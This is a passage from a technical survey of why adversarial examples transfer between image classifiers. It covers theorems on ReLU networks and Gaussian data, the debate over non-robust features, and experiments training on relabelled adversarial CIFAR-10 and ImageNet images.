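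A ReLU unit computes max(0, w·x + b). A two-layer ReLU network sums the outputs of many such units, each multiplied by an output weight. In Theorem 15, the output weights are nonnegative, and the network returns +1 if the sum exceeds a positive threshold and −1 otherwise.

Under this restriction, the total is a convex function of the input, so the inputs labelled −1 form a convex region. Such a region is an intersection of half-spaces, each defined by a condition of the form u·x + a ≤ 0. For any training points p from class −1 and q from class +1, every accurate network puts p inside the region and q outside it, so q violates at least one condition that p satisfies. Moving in the direction q − p therefore increases u·x + a for that condition. A long enough move in this direction from any input labelled −1 violates the condition and changes the label. The published proof includes the claim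 that the move increases u·x + a for every condition. This is false in general, but an increase for one condition is enough to change the label.

The direction q − p depends only on two training points, so it is adversarial for every accurate network of this kind, whatever its width. It also works on inputs outside the training set. But the theorem covers only inputs labelled −1, and it fails once output weights can be negative. On a single input x, the sum

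max(0, x − 0.5) − 2·max(0, x − 1) + max(0, x − 1.5)

is positive only between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose the network returns +1 there and −1 elsewhere. With p = 0 and q = 1 the direction is "to the right", but an input at 3 can move right forever without changing its label. Ordinary networks have output weights of both signs, so the theorem does not apply to them.

The direction q − p for ReLU networks transfers to linear classifiers because it is also adversarial for every linear separator, but the max-margin direction of the linear classifiers need not transfer to ReLU networks. The paper's example has points (−1, 1) and (1, 1) in class +1 and (0, −1) in class −1, and the max-margin direction is (0, 1). The network in the appendix mislabels two of the three points, but a simpler one proves the claim. It computes max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁), which is |x₁|, and returns +1 when this exceeds ½. This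 network labels all three points correctly and ignores x₂, so no move along (0, 1) changes its output. The class-mean direction is also (0, 1) here, because averaging the two positive points cancels their first coordinates.

Experiments on MNIST show the same asymmetry. Charles and colleagues trained 50 neural networks and 50 linear support vector machines, each on 10,000 randomly chosen images, and attacked them with 40 steps of PGD. Examples made on the networks fooled the linear models much more often than random noise did, but examples made on the linear models fooled the networks only slightly more often than noise did. These results agree with the theorem but don't test it, because the networks had output weights of both signs and the attacks had a size limit.

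### Clustered data and gradient flow

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) removes the restriction on output weights and bounds the size of the perturbation, but it assumes a particular kind of data and a particular training method.

The data form k clusters in d dimensions. Each cluster has a centre μⱼ of length √d and a label yⱼ, and its points scatter around the centre with normal noise of standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in every coordinate. The centres must be nearly orthogonal, and there cannot be too many of them:

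k·(max|μᵢ·μⱼ| + 4σ√d·ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d·ln d + 1)/10

For ten exactly orthogonal clusters with σ = 1, this condition requires d to be at least about 51 million. If the noise is much smaller, with σ = 1/√d, about 3,400 dimensions are enough.

The networks are two-layer ReLU networks of any width, and training adjusts both layers by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that once the training loss is low enough, the weights converge in direction to a solution of the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every training example a signed score of at least 1. A solution of these conditions need not have the smallest weights, but Frei and colleagues prove their results for all such solutions.

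With at least k·(ln d)² training examples, and not an astronomically large number, every such network classifies nearly all new inputs correctly. Yet a single vector fools it:

z = η·(y₁μ₁ + … + yₖμₖ)

The scaling factor η is positive. Subtracting y·z from an input changes the label the network assigns with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is an error rate fixed in advance, not the limit on perturbation size. If each class contains at least a fixed share of the clusters, the length of z is at most a constant times √(d/k).

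When the two classes have the same number of clusters, z points along the class-mean direction. If the centres are also orthogonal, half the difference between the class means has length √(d/k), the same order as the bound on z. The theorem therefore describes a nonlinear setting in which the mean shift of Tramèr and colleagues works. They had to assume that a network's feature map carries the shift in the right direction, while Frei and colleagues derive the network's vulnerability from how it was trained.

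The perturbation is universal because it is the same for every input, apart from its sign. It transfers because it depends on the cluster centres and labels but not on the network's width or starting weights. If two networks are trained on separate samples, the perturbation fools each on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs, so it fools both on at least a fraction 1 − 2ε.

### What training adds

A different classifier for the same data can withstand much larger perturbations. Frei and colleagues build a network with one ReLU unit per cluster. Each unit has weights 4μⱼ/d and offset −2, so it is active on its own cluster and inactive on the others. With high probability, changing this network's label takes a perturbation longer than √d/8. No classifier can withstand perturbations longer than a constant times √d, because the clusters are only that far apart.

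For example, suppose there are 100 orthogonal clusters in 10,000 dimensions, 50 in each class, with no noise. A shift of length 10 can change the label given by a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of all yⱼμⱼ. The network with one unit per cluster tolerates any shift shorter than 50, because near a given input it responds only to changes along one centre. The linear classifier responds to changes along all 100, and their effects add up. The proof shows that the trained ReLU networks behave like the linear classifier in this respect. It gives the length of z only up to a constant, so it does not determine how many clusters are needed before the trained networks are clearly less robust.

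Data and accuracy alone therefore do not explain why z transfers. In the earlier example with 400 weak coordinates, the mean shift turned one class into the other, so no accurate classifier could be robust to it. Here, the shifted inputs stay close to their original clusters, so an accurate classifier can still label them correctly. Separately trained networks share the weakness because gradient flow leads them all to the same kind of solution. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which does not use gradient training, can be robust to shifts of order √d when the clusters are tight.

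The preference for small weights may explain this. Suppose a class has m orthogonal clusters with centres of length 1, and the network has to give each centre a score of 1. It can use one shared unit whose input weights point along the sum of the centres, or a separate unit for each centre. For a given score, half the sum of a unit's squared weights is smallest when its input and output weights have equal length. This minimum is √m for the shared unit and m in total for the separate units, so sharing needs less total weight by this measure.

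A different activation function can reverse this. *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2024) proposed a polynomial ReLU, which reduces a unit's output when the angle between its weights and the input is large. For inputs of length 1, it multiplies the usual ReLU output by the cosine of that angle, raised to the power p − 1. The cosine between the shared unit's weights and each centre is only 1/√m, so the total weight size it needs rises to m^(p/2), while the separate units still need m.

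| Cost for a class with 12 clusters | One shared unit | One unit per cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ReLU | 3.5 | 12 |
| Polynomial ReLU with p = 3 | 41.6 | 12 |

Separate units become more efficient when p exceeds 2. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proves that gradient flow finds a nearly optimally robust classifier under the same condition. The proof follows training with a squared loss and small starting weights, and does not rely on this efficiency comparison. With centres of length 1, no classifier can withstand perturbations of length 0.71 and remain accurate, and the trained network comes close to that limit when the noise is small. In an experiment with 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions, a network with p = 3 was nearly optimal, while an ordinary ReLU network, a deeper one, a tanh network and a linear classifier were all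 much less robust. The data were the same in each case, so the difference came from the model and its training.

### Training that stops after finitely many steps

Frei and colleagues' theorem describes the limit of endless training, and real networks may not get close to that limit. *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) studies a network with two ReLU units and two training points, −1 and +1. The best boundary is at 0, and gradient descent converges to it, but for almost all starting weights the distance from the best margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, such as from a million to a trillion.

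Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, avoid this problem by analysing ordinary gradient descent after a finite number of steps. They assume orthogonal clusters, small starting weights and fixed output weights. Each unit learns nearly the average of all the cluster centres on its side, positive or negative. The network classifies almost all clean inputs correctly, but a suitable perturbation of order √(d/k) makes it misclassify almost all of them. The attack uses the same sum of signed centres as Frei and colleagues' theorem. The proof needs d to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰, so it too covers only very high-dimensional data.

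They also keep the inputs the same but label each one with its cluster instead of its class. Gradient descent then learns a separate direction for each cluster centre, and combining the network's outputs into two classes gives a classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. This robustness depends on gradient descent as well as the finer labels, because another network fits the same labels perfectly and still fails after a perturbation of order √(d/k).

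The effect also appears in networks trained on real images. Li and colleagues divided the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 on the two group labels and another on the original ten, then scored both on the two-group task. The network trained on ten labels was more accurate under PGD attacks, and the same was true on MNIST when the task was to tell odd digits from even ones. They attacked each network directly, so the experiments do not show whether finer labels also reduce transfer between networks.

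### A shared attack without a shared direction

A more general question is whether a single attack must exist that fools all models whenever each model can be fooled by some attack. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, answer it for attackers and defenders with limited computing power. They measure that power by the size of the circuit each side can use. For every classification task that is learnable with circuits somewhat smaller than √S, they prove that at least one of two things exists:

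- an attacker of size about S that fools every defender much smaller than √S;
- a defence of size about S that withstands every attacker much smaller than √S.

The attacker in the first case sends its inputs without seeing any defender's model, much as Tramèr and colleagues' attacker does. But these inputs only have to be hard for the defenders to distinguish from natural ones. They don't have to be slightly altered versions of real inputs, so the theorem does not imply that any small perturbation transfers.

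The result does not fully carry over to generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a generative task for which neither the attack nor the defence exists when the attacker's advantage is slightly less than quadratic. A defender can withstand attacks on this task by doing extra computation after it receives the input.

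## The non-robust features account: definitions and a Gaussian model

The theorems so far trace shared weaknesses to the shape of the data or to the way networks train. Ilyas and colleagues start from the goal of training, which is usually accuracy alone. A faint texture that people cannot see serves that goal as well as a cat's ears do if both predict "cat" equally well. An attacker limited to small changes cannot remove the ears, but may be able to alter the texture so that it indicates "dog".

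The distinction between robust and fragile patterns therefore depends on human judgment. The limit ε represents changes that people would not notice or would consider unimportant, and ordinary training does not use it.

### Usefulness and robustness

A feature is any function f that turns an input into a single number, such as one entry in the list that a feature map φ produces. Ilyas and colleagues shift and scale every feature so that, averaged over the data distribution,

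E[f(x)] = 0 and E[f(x)²] = 1

Without this step, multiplying a feature by 10 would make it look ten times as useful. For labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ

When the classes are equally common, the left-hand side is the correlation between the feature and the label, so it cannot exceed 1. A useful feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if it stays correlated with the label when an attacker picks the worst allowed perturbation r for each input:

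E[min over allowed r of y·f(x + r)] ≥ γ

A feature is useful but non-robust if its usefulness is clearly above zero but it fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0. The attacker can therefore make the feature's average correlation with the label negative.

In this framework, a classifier computes a weighted sum of its features and returns the sign. The simplest training loss is the average of −y times that sum. A feature affects this loss only through its usefulness, so training does not favour robust features. Adversarial training replaces this loss with its highest value over all allowed perturbations, which penalises weight on non-robust features.

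The two measurements used earlier to show that an accurate classifier can have a small Δ also illustrate these definitions. For a linear feature f(x) = a·x/s, where s is the standard deviation of a·x over both classes together, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, showed that an attack lowers the usefulness by a fixed amount. Under an l2 limit,

usefulness under attack = usefulness − ε·‖a‖/s

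| | First measurement | Second measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Class averages | +3 and −3 | +0.3 and −0.3 |
| Standard deviation within a class | 10 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation over both classes (s) | 10.44 | 0.316 |
| Usefulness | 3/10.44 = 0.29 | 0.3/0.316 = 0.95 |
| Usefulness under attack, ε = 0.5 | 0.29 − 0.05 = 0.24 | 0.95 − 1.58 = −0.63 |

The first measurement is a weak but robust feature, and the second is a strong but non-robust one. If the weight vector has a fixed length, the simple loss gives the second feature 3.3 times the weight of the first. Adversarial training with ε = 0.5 reduces that ratio to about 0.02. The label "non-robust" depends on ε. At ε = 0.2, the second feature keeps a usefulness of 0.32 and counts as robust.

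The class-mean direction in this example follows the robust feature, not the fragile one that dominates the classifier.

Usefulness is an average, so a useful feature can still point to the wrong class on some inputs. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, looked for such cases among 50,000 unaltered ImageNet images. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 correctly classified 2,140 images (4.3%) that a standard one got wrong, and the reverse happened on 5,002. They attribute the 2,140 errors to misleading non-robust features, and found that removing fine detail let the standard network classify up to 31.8% of those images correctly. But they had selected images on which that network failed, so any alteration could only raise its accuracy. Cropping 2% from the edges also replaced about a third of the group with other images, which suggests that many were borderline cases.

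### Two Gaussian classes

To study vulnerability exactly, Ilyas and colleagues use data in which both classes follow normal distributions. Each label is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is drawn from

x ~ N(y·μ, Σ)

The class means are μ and −μ, and both classes share a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how inputs spread around their class mean. The learner chooses the mean and covariance that make the data most likely, by minimising the average negative log-likelihood. With unlimited data it recovers the true μ and Σ. It then assigns a new input x to the class under which x is more likely. The sign of x·Σ⁻¹μ determines that class, so the classifier is linear with weights Σ⁻¹μ.

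The learned covariance defines the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from its class mean in standard deviations. If the variances are 1.6 and 0.4, one unit along the first axis is 0.79 standard deviations and one unit along the second is 1.58, but both steps count equally toward an l2 limit. An attacker can therefore cause a large change in Mahalanobis distance with a small l2 change by moving inputs along directions in which they normally vary little. Ilyas and colleagues equate non-robust features with this mismatch between the two distances.

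Their Theorem 1 measures the mismatch. Instead of a fixed limit, the attacker faces a penalty for the size of the perturbation, with a constant C that sets how heavy the penalty is. C must be greater than 1 divided by the smallest variance. In d dimensions, the attack raises the loss by

added loss = tr[(I + (CΣ − I)⁻¹)²] − d

where I is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The proof is easiest to follow one direction at a time. In a direction with variance v:

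1. The best perturbation is the input's deviation from its class mean, multiplied by 1/(Cv − 1).
2. Adding it stretches the deviation by a factor of 1 + 1/(Cv − 1), which equals Cv/(Cv − 1).
3. The squared deviation divided by v averages 1 before the attack, so the attack adds (Cv/(Cv − 1))² − 1. Summing over all directions gives the theorem.

With C = 4 in two dimensions, the results are as follows.

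| Variances | Added loss, first direction | Added loss, second direction | Total | Typical perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 1.56 | 0.47 |
| 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.41 | 6.11 | 6.52 | 1.08 |

The total variance is 2 in both cases, but the uneven data are about four times as vulnerable by this measure, almost entirely because of the low-variance direction. Equal variances minimise the added loss for a given total variance, which is also part of the theorem. This is because lowering the variance in one direction adds more loss than raising it by the same amount in another removes.

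The published statement penalises the length of the perturbation, but its formula is correct only for a penalty on the squared length. With the printed penalty, the loss would eventually grow faster than the penalty, so the attacker would gain by lengthening the perturbation without limit. The proof also omits the factor of ½ in the Gaussian log-likelihood, so the correct added losses are half as large, at 0.78 and 3.26. Correcting these two errors does not change the ranking.

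Part of the fourfold difference comes from the size of the attack. The penalty is the same in both cases, but the attacker makes perturbations more than twice as long on the uneven data (the last column gives the root-mean-square length). Raising C to about 6.03 for the uneven data reduces this length to 0.47, matching the other case, and the added loss falls from 6.52 to 2.16. At equal perturbation size, the mismatch raises the added loss from 1.56 to 2.16, or about 39%.

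The added loss does not depend on μ, so it is the same whether the classes nearly coincide or lie far apart. The attacker in Theorem 1 pushes each input further from its own class mean, which also moves many inputs further from the other class. The added loss therefore measures how much worse the perturbed data fit the learned distribution, and a classifier's error rate must be calculated separately.

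### What adversarial training does to the covariance

Theorem 2 describes a learner that fits the same two distributions while an attacker perturbs the inputs. It learns the true mean but a different covariance. In a direction where the true variance is v, the learned variance is

v/2 + 1/λ + √(v/λ + v²/4)

The number λ decreases as ε grows. The proof bounds the average squared length of the perturbations instead of bounding each one, which makes little difference in high dimensions. It covers only values of ε below some positive threshold.

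The learner fits inputs that the attacker has spread out, so it overestimates every variance, and the factor is larger where the true variance is smaller. With true variances of 1.6 and 0.4 and λ = 2, which corresponds to perturbations of typical length 0.56, it learns variances of 2.5 and 1.19. The ratio between the variances falls from 4 to 2.1, which brings the learned distance closer to the attacker's l2 distance.

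With class means of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), this changes the classifier as follows, where Δ is again the cosine between the weights and the class-mean direction.

| | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.63, 2.50) | (0.40, 0.84) |
| Δ | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| Clean accuracy | 96.1% | 95.5% |
| Accuracy under the worst perturbation of length 1 | 62.2% | 66.3% |
| Accuracy after a class-mean shift of length 1 | 69.8% | 69.0% |

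Adversarial training makes the classifier rely less on the low-variance direction, which lowers clean accuracy a little and adds some robustness. It also turns the weights towards the class-mean direction. Theorem 3 proves a worst-case version of this effect: for the least favourable class means, Δ is higher after adversarial training. In more than two dimensions, Δ does not necessarily rise for every choice of means.

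As the last row of the table shows, moving both class means part of the way to their midpoint reduces the average signed score of any linear classifier without an offset by the same proportion, whatever its weights. Adversarial training therefore cannot protect such a classifier from the mean shift of Tramèr and colleagues. In the Gaussian model, it removes only the extra advantage an attacker gets from fragile directions.

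A robust classifier is not always less accurate. Ilyas and colleagues also describe two-dimensional data that a classifier can label with perfect accuracy and robustness. Adversarial training on this data produces the robust boundary, whereas standard training produces one that is accurate but fragile.

The loss of accuracy can be much larger on real images than in the two-dimensional example. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) compared standard and adversarial training on five sets of medical images. On one set, PathMNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy (averaged equally over the classes) from 88.55% to 76.08%. On test images altered by blur, noise and other distortions, it raised accuracy from 24.89% to 45.78%. This fits the idea that fragile patterns are useful on familiar images, though adversarial training may also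 lower accuracy for other reasons, such as being a harder problem to learn.

The Gaussian learner relies less on a fragile feature but does not discard it. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) reports that models trained adversarially to reproduce their inputs drop non-robust features altogether. It proposes that this happens because each feature an attacker can flip adds to the loss and interferes with others stored in the same network. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) extends the linear analysis to data with several blocks of features, whose usefulness and robustness can be varied separately.

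### The missing step from vulnerability to transfer

None of the three theorems concerns transfer. Every standard learner in the Gaussian model recovers the same mean and covariance, so they all learn the same classifier, and an attack on one trivially works on the others. The model therefore cannot explain transfer between networks that have learned different things.

Ilyas and colleagues argue informally that separately trained models learn similar non-robust features, and they support this claim with experiments. The definitions do not guarantee this similarity, because a dataset may contain many useful non-robust features and two accurate models could rely on different ones, like the classifiers described earlier that each look at only one half of an image.

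Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, provide some evidence that different models share features. The neural tangent kernel measures how similarly a network's outputs for two inputs respond to a change in its weights. In the limit of infinitely wide networks, the kernel stays fixed during training, so decomposing it gives a list of features before training starts. For CIFAR-10 cars and planes, the leading features looked very similar across seven architectures. However, these features also tended to be the robust ones, while attacks depend on non-robust ones. The decomposition describes very wide networks trained with small steps, and ordinary networks can change their features considerably during training.

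### Does the definition pick out the right features?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published several researchers' comments on the paper and its authors' replies. Goh looked for useful non-robust features among linear features that separate CIFAR-10 trucks from frogs. He found that none of the main directions in which the images vary was both useful and non-robust. Directions corresponding to fine detail were less robust but also less useful. He then built useful non-robust features in two ways.

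One was to add up many fragile features that are almost useless individually, as in the earlier example with 400 coordinates. Each coordinate has a usefulness of only 0.10, but their sum has a usefulness of 0.89. An attacker who can move every coordinate by 0.2 reverses the sum's correlation with the label. Goh considers this construction closest to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

The other construction mixes a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one. For example, let g always equal the label, and let h = z/0.01, where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 that has nothing to do with the label. The mixture

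f = (g + h)/√2

has a usefulness of 0.71, all of which comes from g. An attacker with ε = 0.1 can move z by ten standard deviations, which lowers the usefulness under attack to about −6.4. The mixture therefore counts as a useful non-robust feature, although its fragile part predicts nothing. Goh calls such features contaminated, and describes finding a definition that excludes them as an open problem.

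In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agree that the definition allows contaminated features but argue that their experiments rule out such features as the main explanation. They had trained new networks on adversarial images labelled with the attacker's chosen class, and these networks still classified many ordinary images correctly. If the attacks had reversed only the useless part of contaminated features, the new networks would have learned the wrong labels from the intact robust part. This argument supports the empirical claim, but the definition remains too broad, as both the original paper and the reply acknowledge.

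Nakkiran (2019) goes further in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calling the definition vacuous because every data distribution has non-robust features under it. Usefulness depends only on a feature's values at inputs that occur in the data, whereas robustness also depends on its values at perturbed inputs, which may never occur naturally. Changing any robust feature's values only at nearby inputs that have zero probability can therefore produce a function that is exactly as useful but that an attacker can reverse.

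The objection is much weaker if only certain functions count as features. If the data vary in every direction, a linear feature's values on the data determine its values everywhere, so changing it at unnatural inputs also changes it on the data. But for neural networks, it is hard to say which functions should count. Whether a dataset "contains" non-robust features then depends partly on the models that learn from it, which weakens the claim that the features belong to the data alone.

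Tsilivis and Kempe later replaced correlation with accuracy in the definition. In their version, a feature is useful if its sign predicts the label better than always guessing the more common class, and non-robust if an attack brings that accuracy close to zero. This makes the definition easier to extend to many classes, but it does not exclude contaminated features. For example, if the noise in the mixture above is normal, the mixture's sign matches the label on 84% of clean inputs but almost never under attack.

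Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that Ilyas and colleagues judged whether features are useful only by training with labels. They call a feature truly useful only if several learning methods can all use it, including methods that learn from unlabelled images. On CIFAR-10 images altered to keep only non-robust features, the worst of four methods reached 31% of the accuracy it achieved with the original images, compared with 79% for images altered to keep only robust features. However, Li, Wang and colleagues extracted the non-robust features from networks trained with labels, so the other methods may depend on non-robust features that this procedure did not capture.

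### Vulnerability without fragile features in the data

Nakkiran also built a dataset that he argues has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition, yet still produces a fragile network. Its images are the size of CIFAR-10 images and are almost entirely black or white. Each pixel is

x = η·(y + u)

where u is random noise between −0.1 and 0.1. The number η is the same for the whole image and equals −1 with probability 0.1 and +1 otherwise, so about one image in ten has the wrong label.

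A classifier that checks whether the average pixel is positive gives the right colour even if an attacker moves every pixel by 0.9. Average brightness is also robust under the formal definition. Its usefulness is 0.8 because label noise weakens the correlation. An attack with ε = 0.01 lowers it only to 0.79.

Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it labelled 99.9% of them as given, including the mislabelled ones. Changing each pixel by at most 0.01 then flipped its predicted label on almost every test image. To fit the wrong labels, the network has to assign opposite labels to images that differ only in faint noise, so its output must change sharply between nearby images. After a single pass through the training data, the network was still robust. The vulnerability here comes from overfitting label noise. Networks trained on separate samples would overfit different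 images, so such overfitting gives little reason to expect their adversarial examples to transfer.

Engstrom and colleagues accept the example and say that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They claim that some do, so fixing flaws such as overfitting would not make models robust. They also say they never claimed that the dataset is the only cause, since some useful non-robust features may be learnable only by certain architectures. A feature that only one architecture can learn does not help attacks transfer to another. They add that the squares dataset itself shows that data matters, because the same networks stay robust on it without label noise or overfitting.

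Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often each cause occurs. They attacked a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, then compared how four other networks of the same design responded to the clean and perturbed images. They classed an adversarial example as a bug of the attacked network if the other networks' outputs hardly changed. They inferred that the attack had altered features of the data if the outputs changed about as much as they do between ordinary images of the two classes. Many of the successful examples at small ε were bugs, while most at larger ε involved features.

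This measure relies on an example's effect on other networks to determine whether features are involved, so it cannot independently confirm that shared features cause transfer. A separate test gives the distinction some support. Ordinary adversarial examples kept the attacker's label about 95% of the time after the random crops, flips and colour changes used in training, while examples built not to transfer kept it 4% of the time and usually went back to the correct label.

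## Training on mislabelled adversarial images: the evidence for useful non-robust features

Nobody can list the fragile patterns in a set of photographs, so Ilyas and colleagues tested for them indirectly. They altered the training images so that only certain patterns usefully predicted the label, trained a new network on these images, and measured its accuracy on ordinary test images. If a network learns to recognise cats in ordinary photographs from training images in which only fragile patterns match the label "cat", those patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs of cats.

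### Images that look wrongly labelled

The main experiment has four steps:

1. Train a standard ResNet-50 on the original images.
2. Choose a new label t for each training image and run a targeted PGD attack that makes the network return t.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label t.
4. Train a new network on the stored images in the ordinary way, and test it on the original test set with the correct labels.

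On CIFAR-10, the attack took 100 steps under an l2 limit of 0.5. A change at that limit, spread evenly over an image's 3,072 colour values, shifts each value by about 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. A person still sees the original object, so the labels look wrong.

In the random version, t is equally likely to be any class, so about one CIFAR-10 image in ten keeps its own label. In the fixed version, t is always the next class in the list, so all bird images get the label "cat" and all cat images get the label "deer". Ilyas and colleagues ran both versions on CIFAR-10 and on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts some ImageNet classes into nine broad groups such as dogs and insects.

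| Training set | Accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set | Accuracy on the Restricted ImageNet test set |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, fixed labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 figures are easier to interpret than those for Restricted ImageNet because CIFAR-10's ten classes are equally common, so guessing gives 10%, whereas 118 of the 203 ImageNet classes underlying Restricted ImageNet are breeds of dog. The networks trained on relabelled CIFAR-10 images also reached 55% (random) and 44% (fixed) on CIFAR-10.1, a test set collected later by other researchers, so the result does not depend on quirks of the original test images.

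### Why fixed relabelling is the stronger test

The network can learn only from the perturbation when labels are random, because the visible object does not predict the label. With fixed labels, the visible object predicts the label perfectly, since every image that looks like a bird, for example, is labelled "cat". A network that learned this rule would call real birds cats and score close to 0% on the test set. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on the perturbations even though an easy visible rule was available.

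The earlier example with two measurements shows how this can happen. The robust measurement averages +3 and −3 in the two classes, and the fragile one averages +0.3 and −0.3. The best classifier relies almost entirely on the fragile measurement, so an attack with ε = 0.5 moves that measurement by about 0.5 and barely changes the robust one.

Swapping all the labels gives inputs from class −1 the new label +1. Their first measurement still averages −3, but their second averages −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2. The best linear classifier for the relabelled data gives the first measurement a small weight with the wrong sign and the second a large weight with the right sign. It classifies 99.8% of the original inputs correctly, although every label in its training data was wrong.

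At ε = 0.2, the second measurement averages −0.1 after the attack, and the new classifier misclassifies nearly every original input. Fixed relabelling works in this example only if the perturbation is large enough to reverse a useful feature. A useful feature that the perturbation can reverse is non-robust.

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the new network had also learned the visible rule by scoring its answers against shifted labels, for which "cat" is the right answer to a picture of a bird. They also repeated the experiment with an adversarially trained source network. Nakkiran ran the fixed version with ResNet-18 networks, larger perturbations and 10 attack steps. He then tried an attack designed not to transfer. Each step lowers both the source network's loss for the target label and the average loss of ten other networks for the correct label.

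| Source of the perturbations (CIFAR-10, fixed labels) | Answers matching the true label | Answers matching the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, standard network, l2 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
| Ilyas and colleagues, adversarially trained network, l2 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, l2 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, PGD, l-infinity | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, l2 | 2.8% | 70.8% |
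| Nakkiran, non-transferring attack, l-infinity | 2.5% | 75.9% |

Engstrom and colleagues cite the first row as evidence that networks can prefer non-robust features to robust ones. This preference is not general, because in the l-infinity PGD run the new network followed the visible object more often than the perturbation. Even in that run, its accuracy on true labels was more than twice chance.

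The non-transferring attack fooled the source network on about 99% of images, but a new network trained on the altered images learned almost nothing about real ones. An attack can therefore succeed without altering useful features, so the success of the main experiment depends on what standard PGD changes in an image.

Nakkiran also points out a security risk, which follows from renaming the labels in the fixed version. An attacker who perturbs every training image towards the next class but leaves the correct labels in place could make the trained network classify test images as the previous class. From the original figures, he infers that this would happen to 43.7% of CIFAR-10 test images, with cats classified as birds and dogs as deer.

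### Faint traces of robust features

A robust feature can also help a network learn from randomly labelled images. Engstrom and colleagues describe a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and that an attack can change by only, say, 0.1. Random labelling makes the feature uncorrelated with the label. The attack then moves the feature 0.1 towards the label on every image, which creates a correlation of 0.1. A network can learn from this weak correlation because the rest of the visible image does not predict the label, and on real images the same feature fully predicts the class. If the labels are swapped instead, the correlation starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9, so a network that learns from the feature would still associate it with the wrong class.

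Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect. He trained a robust linear classifier on CIFAR-10 and kept its ten outputs, one for each class, as features. Because these features are linear, he could calculate exactly how robust they are. He then trained a new linear classifier on each relabelled dataset, using only these ten features. Accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% after training on the random version and 6.81% after training on the fixed version, below the 10% expected from guessing.

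Goh gives the 23.5% as part of a total of 88%, but the random version reaches only 63.3% on CIFAR-10. He does not explain where the 88% comes from. It matches the 87.9% for Restricted ImageNet and is close to the 87.7% that Ilyas and colleagues report for another altered CIFAR-10 set, in which no labels change. Since Goh trained and tested on CIFAR-10, 63.3% is the right comparison, and it makes the leak look larger. Robust features alone achieve 13.5 of the 53.3 percentage points above guessing, or about a quarter, compared with 17% if the total were 88%. Goh also calls the 23.5% a weak lower bound, because nonlinear robust features might achieve more.

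Another result from Ilyas and colleagues suggests a leak of about this size. When they made the random version by attacking an adversarially trained network, which relies mostly on robust features, the new network reached 25.2% accuracy.

Engstrom and colleagues accept Goh's finding and say they created the fixed version partly to rule out such leaks. Goh agrees that the fixed version supports their main claim, because he found no leak in it.

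Later experiments suggest that leakage explains only part of the random result too. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, chose random labels only from the nine wrong classes. A picture of a cat then never has the label "cat", so the visible object counts slightly against the correct answer, and a leak has to overcome this. Their new networks still reached 77.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with l2 perturbations. With fixed labels they reached 42.8%, close to the original result. Attacks that changed only a few pixels gave 54.9% with random labels but 16.8% with fixed ones.

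*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) offers another partial explanation. It reports that perturbations contain features of the target class that people can identify, and suggests that new networks learn from these. This would challenge the view that people cannot understand non-robust features, but not the claim that these features are fragile. A pattern can be recognisable in the perturbation alone and still be so faint in the image that a small change reverses it.

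### Is the new network copying the old one?

In another *Distill* comment, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Eric Wallace interpreted the experiment as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another. The perturbations come from the source network, so they may pass on what that network has learned. Wallace showed that networks can also learn from other data that seems meaningless to people, such as images with a model's wrong labels. In one experiment, a network learned to classify MNIST digits by training on pictures of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

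In their reply, Engstrom and colleagues consider two meanings of distillation. One is recovering the source network's weights, but the new network cannot simply be doing this, because the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures. The other is learning the same features, which they say is their own hypothesis. A new network that had copied features useful only for fooling the source network would do badly on real test images.

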